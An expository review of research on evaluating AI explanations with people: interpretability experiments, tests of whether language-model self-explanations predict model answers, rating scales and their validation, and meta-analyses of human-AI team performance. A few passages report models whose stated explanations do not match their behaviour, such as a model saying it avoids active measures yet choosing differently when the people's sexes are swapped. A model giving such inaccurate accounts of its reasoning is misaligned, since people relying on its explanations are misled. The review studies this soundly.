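Some models are simple enough to show in full, without a separate explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps, using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that added up either two or eight weighted features, with the weights either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was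 presented.

In the first experiment, participants saw ten apartments for practice. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. People who could see all eight weights guessed less accurately than the other groups, including those who saw no weights.

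Part of the reason may be that eight weights are harder to combine than two. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which a patient person can work out. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern with 1,000 participants. The more operations a model needed to compute its output, the less accurately people could run it by hand or predict the effect of a small change to the input.

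Being able to predict the two-feature model did not make people better at using it. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw eight features and no weights, though they would have done better by accepting the model's price.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the price it predicted was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

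The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, but showing the weights made no significant difference when a red message warned people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The researchers conclude that the numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

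They also suggest that predicting the model well may have done some harm. People who couldn't see the weights wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low when predicting its output. That low guess was still on the screen when they gave their own price, and may have moved their estimate in the right direction. This can't fully explain the harm, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and visible weights still did harm when there was no warning. All four experiments used the same kind of model and lay participants, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms anyway.

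### Can people predict a language model from what it writes?

Language models can explain their answers in fluent sentences, and these explanations often imply how the model would answer other questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

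Chen and colleagues turned this into a test. A language model wrote about ten related questions for each explanation, and three trained annotators judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The explanation's *precision* is the share of these implied answers that match the answers of the model being explained. Its *generality* is the variety of the questions for which it implies an answer, so "humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork".

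On yes/no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards. It fell from 83% to 38% when the models had to justify answers they had not chosen, so it does depend on the explanation's content. But precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations.

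These figures have no baseline without the explanation, so they don't show how much the explanation helped. They also cover only the questions for which the explanation implied an answer, which was 59% of the combined set for the general-knowledge task. The annotators judged what followed from the explanation, so the test measures how consistent the model is with its own explanation more than how well the reader understands the model.

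Later studies added the baseline. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's yes/no answers to altered questions. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, about 14 more correct answers in 700. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people, but a two-point gain in a study this small is weak evidence for that. The more striking result is that confidence rose far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

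Their results also depended on how they altered the questions. When they added helpful context to the original question, people were right 76% of the time without an explanation and 82% with one. When they reversed an assumption in the question, people were right only 36% of the time without an explanation, well below chance, and 40% with one. Many participants seem to have assumed that the model would repeat its first answer, which fails when the change to the question affects the answer. Judging by their written comments, people did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question.

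In the same study, language models acting as predictors gained far more, around 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The human and model results aren't directly comparable, because the human study used only a subset of the questions and the models seem to have been free to decline to guess. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models acting as predictors, so it shows that an explanation contains usable information but not that a person would manage to use it.

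In the largest of these tests, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two features. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations made the predictions more accurate for every tested model, by 4 to 11 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one hypothetical case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

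The type of explanation also affects how well a model's answers can be predicted. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a language model to predict three smaller models' answers to questions about a passage of text. Step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, and naming the most influential sentence raised them by 10 to 17. Naming the most influential word had almost no effect. Rewriting the attributions in more fluent prose added only about 2 points.

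It's not clear how much of these gains comes from information about the particular model. When Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict other models' answers, the gain from reasoning by Llama, one of the three models, fell only from 24.0 points to an average of 18.2. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. This lowered the normalised gain, which had been between 30% and 36%, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues stress that the model's own explanation was consistently better, and take this as evidence that models have some information about how they work that other models lack.

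But most of the gain remained after the swap. This looks a lot like the case of the heatmap that improved the radiologist's diagnoses, since reasoning about a passage can help a predictor with that passage no matter who wrote the reasoning. The swapped explanations could still be accurate, because models that give the same answer may reach it in similar ways. At a minimum, a gain shouldn't count as evidence of self-knowledge until someone has tried the swap.

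Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested a different kind of explanation on unexpected behaviour they found in ordinary use. For example, Google's model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict which edits like this would change the behaviour. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions.

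The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model and asked an investigator to find it. In the new test, the tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The transcript already revealed the feature and the behaviour, so the predictor needed only the connection between them.

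People may misread even text that the model uses. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from models' reasoning about simple arithmetic problems and recorded which deletions changed a later sentence. They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, the sentence that influenced "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the one that stated the distance.

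This question is harder and narrower than asking what the model will answer. Deleting a filler sentence may change only the order in which the model writes things down, and a reader who missed that could still understand the calculation. But the result is a problem for anyone who reads such a text as a record of which thought led to which.

### From correct prediction to understanding

Prediction became the standard test partly because it is easy to score. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) notes that prediction perhaps has a less clear theoretical basis than directly comparing a user's mental model with the real system. It adds that prediction tasks rarely present "the whole truth" of a model at once. A participant sees only a few cases and explanations, and may do well on those while being wrong about the rest of the model.

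A participant can predict a model's output correctly without understanding the model. She may have solved the problem herself, which balanced items guard against, or repeated the model's last answer, which edits that change the output guard against. She may also have multiplied the visible weights without forming any idea of when the model goes wrong. It helps here to ask about something other than the output, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with the overpriced apartment.

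People can also fail a test for reasons other than poor understanding. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said that by the time of the test they found it hard to remember what they had learned. The model may also be inconsistent, so that even someone who understands it cannot say what it will do on a particular run. When Mayne and colleagues ran one model repeatedly on the same questions, they calculated that even a predictor who always knew its most likely answer would achieve only 78% of the possible gain.

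A participant can even predict well from a false belief. Some participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues predicted a simulated AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. The radiologist could easily do the same. If she thinks the bright patch on the heatmap marks the edge of the lung, she will expect the model to flag films with a collapsed lung and a drain, and it will. Her predictions will be as good as those of a colleague who knows the model relies on the drain, as long as every collapsed lung in the test has a drain and no healthy lung does.

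To tell the two apart, the test needs films on which their beliefs lead to different predictions. Examples are an untreated collapsed lung, which the radiologist expects the model to flag and her colleague expects it to miss, and a lung that has fully re-expanded with the drain still in place. A random sample may contain very few of either, so the researchers have to choose them deliberately, which requires some idea of the mistaken beliefs people are likely to hold. Asking participants to describe the rule in their own words is an easy way to find out, although some people can follow a pattern that they can't put into words.

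## Do ratings and simplified tests predict performance on real tasks?

Researchers usually want to know whether an explanation helps people with a real task, such as whether a radiologist reads X-rays better with a heatmap than without one. As stand-ins, they use prediction tests, which take some preparation, or ask people what they think of the explanation, which is much quicker. Either can favour the wrong explanation. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments on judging the fat content of a plate of food.

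### How rating scales work

A rating scale is a set of statements. Participants rate how much they agree with each one, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and researchers add up or average the answers. Using several statements reduces the effect of one badly worded statement and lets researchers check the answers against each other.

Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements. One is roughly "this explanation gave me enough detail", and others cover whether the explanation was complete and useful for the person's goals. The researchers define satisfaction as how far users *feel* they understand the system, so a high score was not meant to prove that they do.

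*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) introduced the System Causability Scale. "Causability" is their word for how well an explanation helps a person understand causes. The scale has ten statements, based on the System Usability Scale, a 1986 questionnaire about software. One is roughly "I could follow the explanations without help". Each answer scores 1 to 5 and the total is divided by 50, so the result runs from 0.2 to 1, and answering "neutral" throughout gives 0.6. The usability scale mixes favourable and unfavourable statements, but all ten statements here are favourable, so a person who politely agrees with everything gives the explanation a high score.

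Researchers who study trust in AI most often use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Seven of its twelve statements express trust, such as confidence in the system, and five express distrust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) stresses that trust is an attitude while reliance is behaviour. A radiologist may say she trusts a model and still overrule it, so a trust score can't replace a record of what she did.

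### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha for a scale. It measures internal consistency, which is how far people who give high answers to one statement also give high answers to the others. For $k$ statements it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to statement $i$ and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of people's total scores. Suppose four radiologists rate a heatmap on three statements:

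| Radiologist | I understand it | It is satisfying | It has enough detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The three variances add up to 5.5, so

$$\alpha = \frac{3}{2}\left(1 - \frac{5.5}{14.5}\right) \approx 0.93$$

If the answers to the three statements were unrelated, the variance of the totals would be only 5.5 and alpha would be 0. Researchers commonly accept an alpha above 0.7.

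Cronbach's alpha measures only how consistent the answers are with one another. Radiologists A and B may have liked the heatmap because it highlighted the spot they already suspected, while C and D may have thought it was broken because it highlighted a chest drain. Alpha would still be 0.93, but the scale would be measuring whether the heatmap agreed with the radiologist. Alpha also rises with the number of statements, so asking the same question several times in different words is an easy way to raise it. If every pair of statements has a correlation of 0.3, four statements give an alpha of about 0.63 and ten give about 0.81.

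Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, asked ten novices and ten machine-learning experts to use the explanation tools in DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. Alpha was 0.74 for the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and 0.60 for a trust questionnaire, a value they call questionable. The trust questionnaire covered familiarity with similar systems, predictability, a general tendency to trust automation, and confidence in this system. A person can know many similar systems and distrust this one, so it isn't surprising that the answers were not very consistent. An average of all four would be hard to interpret. With only 20 people, both alphas are rough estimates. Values like these aren't unusual. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports 0.746 for satisfaction, 0.729 for trust and 0.684 for distrust.

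Abarca and colleagues also conclude that the explanations improved people's confidence in the system and their sense that it was predictable. But everyone in the study saw explanations, so there was no comparison group, and a higher alpha would not have fixed this. Both questionnaires also ask whether the explanations help people decide when to trust the model, so some of the correlation between "satisfaction" and "trust" comes from this overlap.

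### Which scales have researchers validated?

To validate a scale, researchers collect evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. They can ask experts whether the statements cover the subject, use factor analysis to see which statements go together, and check that things known to differ get different scores. They can also ask the same people twice to see whether their answers are stable.

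The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has passed some of these checks. At a meeting of XAI researchers, 35 people judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. Alpha was 0.86. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. The good ones scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, which seems too strong. The bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong, so the test was easy and doesn't show that the scale can distinguish helpful heatmaps from those that are only attractive.

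There is much less evidence for the System Causability Scale (SCS). Holzinger and colleagues illustrated it with one doctor's ratings of a heart-disease risk calculator, which scored 0.86 out of 1. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, describe the validation of the SCS as limited to one small medical pilot. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) says that the design of the SCS put brevity ahead of "absolute validity".

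A later Italian translation raised doubts about one of its statements. In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) asked 15 experts which statements were necessary and scored each one with the content validity ratio, which is 1 if every expert says "necessary" and 0 if exactly half do. They removed the statement that most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations because it scored 0.08, below the required 0.49. They have not yet tested whether people's answers are stable over time.

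The trust questionnaire has had the most thorough test of the three. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The bad chatbot, for example, said that 50 was bigger than 5,000. The single trust score originally proposed did not fit the answers, but separate scores for trust and distrust fitted much better, with alphas of 0.94 and 0.88. The two scores correlated at −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found about −0.95 and concluded that distrust was simply the opposite of trust. Scharowski and colleagues advise against ever combining the scores. They say the split could come partly from the wording, because people sometimes misread negative statements.

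Trust in the chatbot averaged 4.57 out of 7 when it behaved well and 2.00 when it behaved badly, so the questionnaire can detect an obviously bad system. But the participants only watched videos, so the study doesn't show how trust scores relate to reliance. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers modify the trust questionnaires they use in more than half of publications, and few check the new version.

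Newer scales have been developed more systematically. Wijekoon and colleagues built theirs for systems that give several explanations in a conversation, using expert judgements and a large pilot study. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) used factor analysis and alpha, and compared the answers with computed measures of the explanations. But studies still rarely share a scale. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, found that only 19 of 73 papers with user studies used an evaluation framework that appeared in at least one other paper in the review. That makes it hard to compare satisfaction scores across studies.

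Even a well-validated satisfaction scale may not predict how well people work with an explanation. To find out, researchers have to measure satisfaction and performance in the same experiment.

### The food experiments

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested ratings and prediction tasks together. They suspected that a prediction task changes how people use explanations, because it forces them to pay attention to the AI. In a real job, people can ignore the explanation, and they tend to avoid mental effort when they can.

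They showed people 24 photographs of meals. For each one, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. It gave one of two types of explanation:

- **Examples:** four photographs of other meals that the AI considered similar and whose fat content it knew. The person had to work out what they had in common.
- **Rules:** a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised and whose fat content it knew. The person could reason from these general facts to the meal in the photograph.

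The AI was wrong on six of the 24 meals, and the explanations could reveal why. In one case, the list of ingredients included avocado and bacon, but the plate held apples and beets. In another, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the mistake was visible from the similar meals it showed.

In the prediction experiment, participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 183, after excluding those who failed simple attention questions such as what colour the sky is. Everyone saw examples for 12 meals and rules for the other 12.

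In the decision experiment, a different group of people judged the fat content themselves. The researchers recruited 113 people and analysed data from 102. Of those 102, 18 worked without AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, which were again examples for half the meals and rules for the other half.

| Measure | Examples | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction experiment** | | |
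| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Decision experiment** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred explanations based on examples when they had to predict the AI's output, but explanations based on rules when they had to make the decision. A team that relied on preferences from the prediction task would have chosen examples, which people liked less when making decisions.

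The decision experiment also produced a mismatch between preference and performance. People liked and trusted the rules more, but when the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with the examples. When the AI was right, their accuracy was three points higher with the rules, but neither this difference nor the difference in overall accuracy was statistically significant. Taken at face value, the 15-point and three-point differences imply that examples would lead to more correct decisions only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in six. With a more accurate AI, examples could still be the better choice if its errors were especially harmful.

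In this study, ratings matched performance on whether having an explanation was better than having none, but were misleading about which type of explanation was better for catching errors. People who saw explanations of either type rated the AI as more trustworthy and more helpful than people who saw only its recommendations, and they made more correct decisions, 74% against 68%. Without any AI, people were right 46% of the time.

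Buçinca and colleagues attribute the change in preference to mental effort. In the prediction task, people had to study the explanations, and they rated the rules as more demanding. In the decision task, they could decide without studying them. The researchers suspect that people found the ingredient lists too tiring to check, so they accepted the advice, and perhaps also took the complicated explanation as a sign of competence. But the researchers did not ask about mental effort in the decision experiment, so this is still a guess.

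They also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, which resembles the results of the prediction task. The researchers think that talking made people engage more with the explanations. If so, the think-aloud method, a common way to learn how people use a system, can change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. However, this group also differed from the online participants, which could explain some of the change. Their errors did not follow the online pattern either. Many said that examples made mistakes easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with examples.

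### How far the food results carry

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same main results, so the findings are unlikely to be due to chance. But both rounds used one task, online participants and a simulated AI whose mistakes and explanations the researchers designed. A list of ingredients is also an unusual kind of rule, so the results might not carry over to the if-then rules that other studies use.

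The prediction task was also a fairly weak test of understanding. Participants knew the true answer, and the AI was right on 75% of the meals, so anyone who assumed it was always right would have scored about 75%. The average participant scored 64%. No group made predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either type of explanation helped people predict the AI. A prediction test with the controls that Hase and Bansal used might be better at identifying useful explanations, but we can't determine that from the food experiments.

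The gap between preference and performance also appeared in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, which used a real model and medically trained participants.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) found a similar gap when people used explanations to learn a new task. They asked 189 people to work out the best age for others to claim Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone saw the correct answer after each practice case. One group got no explanation, a second got empty explanations that repeated known facts, and a third got useful ones, such as that someone with a long life ahead should wait for higher monthly payments. In a later test without help, the groups' average errors were 2.87, 3.05 and 2.52 years respectively. People who got useful explanations did clearly better than those who got empty ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied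 with the AI agent. The advantage of useful explanations over none was less certain, since it was significant for bonus money earned but not for average error.

Some of the ratings in this study were related to performance. People made smaller errors in the test if they felt that the practice had prepared them well (a correlation of −0.39) or said that the explanations had helped them understand (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent, which included how much people enjoyed using it, had almost no relation to error (−0.07). But people filled in the questionnaire after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus on each question, so seeing a good score may have led them to say that the practice had worked. Ratings collected before the test would be better evidence that people can judge their own understanding.

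Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, tried to design a rating closer to the skill of predicting a system's answers. People rate six statements about how predictable the system seems, such as whether they can tell what it is likely to answer. In an experiment with 200 people and a system that classified the sentiment of texts, higher ratings went with more accurate predictions, but higher trust went with less accurate ones, so a trust questionnaire would have been a poor substitute.

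The new scale was still misleading about how changes to the system affected people's predictions. Adding explanations changed how predictable people rated the system but not how accurately they predicted it. Making the system more random made their predictions less accurate without lowering their ratings. The link between ratings and accuracy may also depend on what else the analysis includes, because accuracy did not predict the rating when Schuff and colleagues reversed the analysis.

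In both of these studies, ratings gave some indication of which people were doing well, but were poor at showing which version of the system helped more. Most researchers who compare explanations want to know the latter. A rating may reflect a person's confidence and ability as well as the explanation, so it can track differences between people even when it misses differences between designs. Ratings don't reliably predict individual performance either. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, they did not detectably predict who answered correctly.

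### What ratings are good for

An explanation that helps people in an experiment won't help them at work if they dislike it enough to turn it off. Buçinca and colleagues say trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and its explanations, and recommend using ratings alongside performance measures. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, similarly argue that how transparent a technology feels affects whether people trust it, are satisfied with it and use it.

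It can also be useful to know when people's feelings about a task don't match their performance. Schuff and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more in classes with active exercises than in lectures, but felt that they had learned less. A test alone would have shown that the exercises worked, but the ratings also showed why students might resist them, which teachers could then address. If radiologists catch more errors with an explanation they dislike, the hospital may likewise need to make the explanation less tiring or show them how it helps.

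For some purposes, a person's opinion is close to what the explanation is meant to achieve. A bank that explains a refused loan may want the applicant to find the reasons clear and to accept that the process was fair. A questionnaire is a sensible way to measure this, since there may be no further decision to score. But the bank would still have to check that the reasons were true. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

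If the goal is for people to use the explanations, measuring their use is better evidence than asking whether they intend to use them. The hospital could count how often radiologists open the heatmap after the first month, and use ratings to find out why some stop. Answers to individual statements can help more here than an overall score. In the DashAI study, for instance, experts were more critical than novices of how detailed and complete the explanations were, which gives the developers something specific to fix.

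## Do explanations improve the decisions they are meant to support?

An application-grounded test of a heatmap needs cases with known diagnoses, radiologists to read them and an AI accurate enough to be useful. Even then, simply comparing the radiologists' results with and without the heatmap can be misleading.

### Four conditions

A full decision experiment compares four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's advice, and the person with both the advice and an explanation. Suppose a radiologist judges whether each of 100 chest X-rays shows a collapsed lung, and the AI is right about 90 of them. These invented results show why all four conditions matter.

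| Condition | Correct on the 90 films the AI gets right | Correct on the 10 it gets wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| AI alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Radiologist with advice | 81 | 5 | 86 |
| Radiologist with advice and heatmap | 86 | 2 | 88 |

The heatmap adds two correct diagnoses, so a paper could fairly report that it improved accuracy. But all that has happened is that the radiologist agrees with the AI more often. She accepts five more pieces of good advice and three more pieces of bad advice, and she comes out ahead only because the AI is usually right. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, then

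$$\text{change in accuracy} = p \times \Delta_{\text{AI right}} + (1-p) \times \Delta_{\text{AI wrong}}$$

Here her accuracy rises by 5.6 percentage points when the AI is right and falls by 30 when it is wrong, so her overall accuracy rises by about 2 points if the AI is right 90% of the time ($p = 0.9$). If the AI were right only 80% of the time, the same shifts would lower her overall accuracy by about 1.6 points.

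Researchers usually hope that explanations will produce *appropriate reliance*, which means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Total accuracy can't show whether this has happened, so the intensive-care design from Dagstuhl has separate analyses for correct and incorrect advice.

The radiologist's 88 correct diagnoses are also fewer than the AI's 90. A person and an AI achieve *complementary performance* when together they beat both the person alone and the AI alone:

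$$\text{team} > \max(\text{person},\ \text{AI})$$

If only accuracy mattered, a hospital would do better to let this AI work alone. But other things often matter too. The law may require a doctor to decide, or one missed emergency may be worse than several false alarms. In such cases, improving on the unaided doctor is a sensible goal in itself.

In some jobs, such as safety driver in a self-driving car, people have to anticipate what the model will do rather than accept or reject its advice. Kenny and colleagues suggest showing the driver explanations alongside the car's planned path and scoring how accurately she predicts phantom braking (braking when nothing is in the way). Because she has to predict the car's behavior anyway, a prediction test would be closer to her real task than to a radiologist's.

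### When the AI is better than the people it advises

Several early experiments reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared those results with what the AI could do alone. Some of the figures they collected are below.

| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
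| Classifying people's income | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the risk of low blood oxygen | AUC | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Judging the fat content of meals | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating apartment prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every row, people did better with the AI than on their own, but worse than the AI alone. The last two rows come from experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (food) and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (apartments).

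The hotel reviews come from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). People working alone did barely better than chance, so anything that made them copy the AI more often would have raised their score. An explanation could have had that effect just by looking authoritative. A task like this also gives people little chance to show they can catch the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues point out that when the AI is much more accurate than people, they may make nearly all of its mistakes and many others.

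### When the AI and the people are about equally good

Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which people and the AI had similar accuracy. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers picked 50 reviews of each kind so that the AI was right on 84% of them. In pilot studies, people had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. On the 20 LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people in the pilot scored 67%.

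The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and had about 100 in each condition after screening. Participants learned the correct answer after every item. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, so they could not earn it just by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

One group worked without the AI. Everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence, such as "62.7%". For the reviews, the researchers had adjusted these percentages to match how often the AI was right. Some participants saw nothing more, while others also saw highlighted text supporting the AI's answer or both possible answers. A fourth version, called adaptive, highlighted text for both answers only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. LIME generated the highlights in some conditions, and one of the researchers chose them by hand in another. For the LSAT, the explanations were short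 written arguments, including arguments for wrong answers.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they scored 89%, and with highlights for the AI's answer they scored 88%. On all three tasks, the teams scored higher than either people or the AI alone. But no type of explanation, including those written by a person, significantly improved on showing the confidence alone.

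On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out on average. The adaptive version was meant to prevent this. It did make people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their final accuracy didn't improve. Doubting the AI only helps someone who can then find the right answer, and the AI made some of its mistakes with high confidence.

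On the book reviews, people were about 5% more accurate on the AI's mistakes when they saw highlights supporting its answer. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to ignore the AI because most of those mistakes were obvious. I would not rely much on either pattern, since each set of reviews contained only eight AI mistakes and the LSAT set contained seven.

The AI's confidence is a hard baseline to beat because it gives users a direct estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong, while a few highlighted words give only indirect evidence. These tasks may also have left little room for explanations to help, because anyone can read a beer review without them. A heatmap that draws attention to a faint line on a crowded X-ray might show a user something she would otherwise have missed.

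### What 106 experiments add up to

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. They found 74 papers describing 106 experiments, which supplied 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a single comparison for one version of the AI's help and one measure of performance, so one experiment can supply several. Later papers sometimes confuse these numbers. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, for instance, describes the analysis as covering 370 studies.

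To compare house prices with diagnoses, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' $g$. This is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary, with a small correction for sample size:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The two baselines were the person alone and either the person or the AI, whichever did better alone.

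| Person with AI, compared with | All results (370) | With explanations (142) | Without explanations (228) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.62 | +0.65 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.21 |

People did considerably better with the AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

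Which partner was stronger mattered much more. The team beat both partners when people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that found both outcomes with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

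Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to put less effort into explanations and more into questions such as how to divide a task between a person and an AI. The evidence for that advice is somewhat limited. The comparison between results with and without explanations is mostly between different experiments, with different tasks, participants and AIs. The results also varied enormously, and about 98% of the variation in the second row came from something other than sampling error. An average close to zero could therefore include explanations that helped in some settings and did harm in others. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect the effects of combinations of factors, such as one type of explanation working with one type of AI.

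Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think they have found one such combination. They recorded, for the same 74 papers, whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. Only ten had conditions with this feedback. When people had explanations and feedback, the human–AI team tended to do better than the better partner working alone ($g = 0.30$, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48). When they had explanations but no feedback, the team did worse than the better partner ($g = -0.31$, from −0.48 to −0.11). In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

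They think people need feedback to learn when an explanation signals a mistake. A radiologist who repeatedly sees the heatmap highlight a chest drain, and then finds that the patient's lung had already re-expanded, may start to distrust the AI on X-rays with drains. If she never sees the outcomes, she can't learn that a highlighted drain may signal a mistake.

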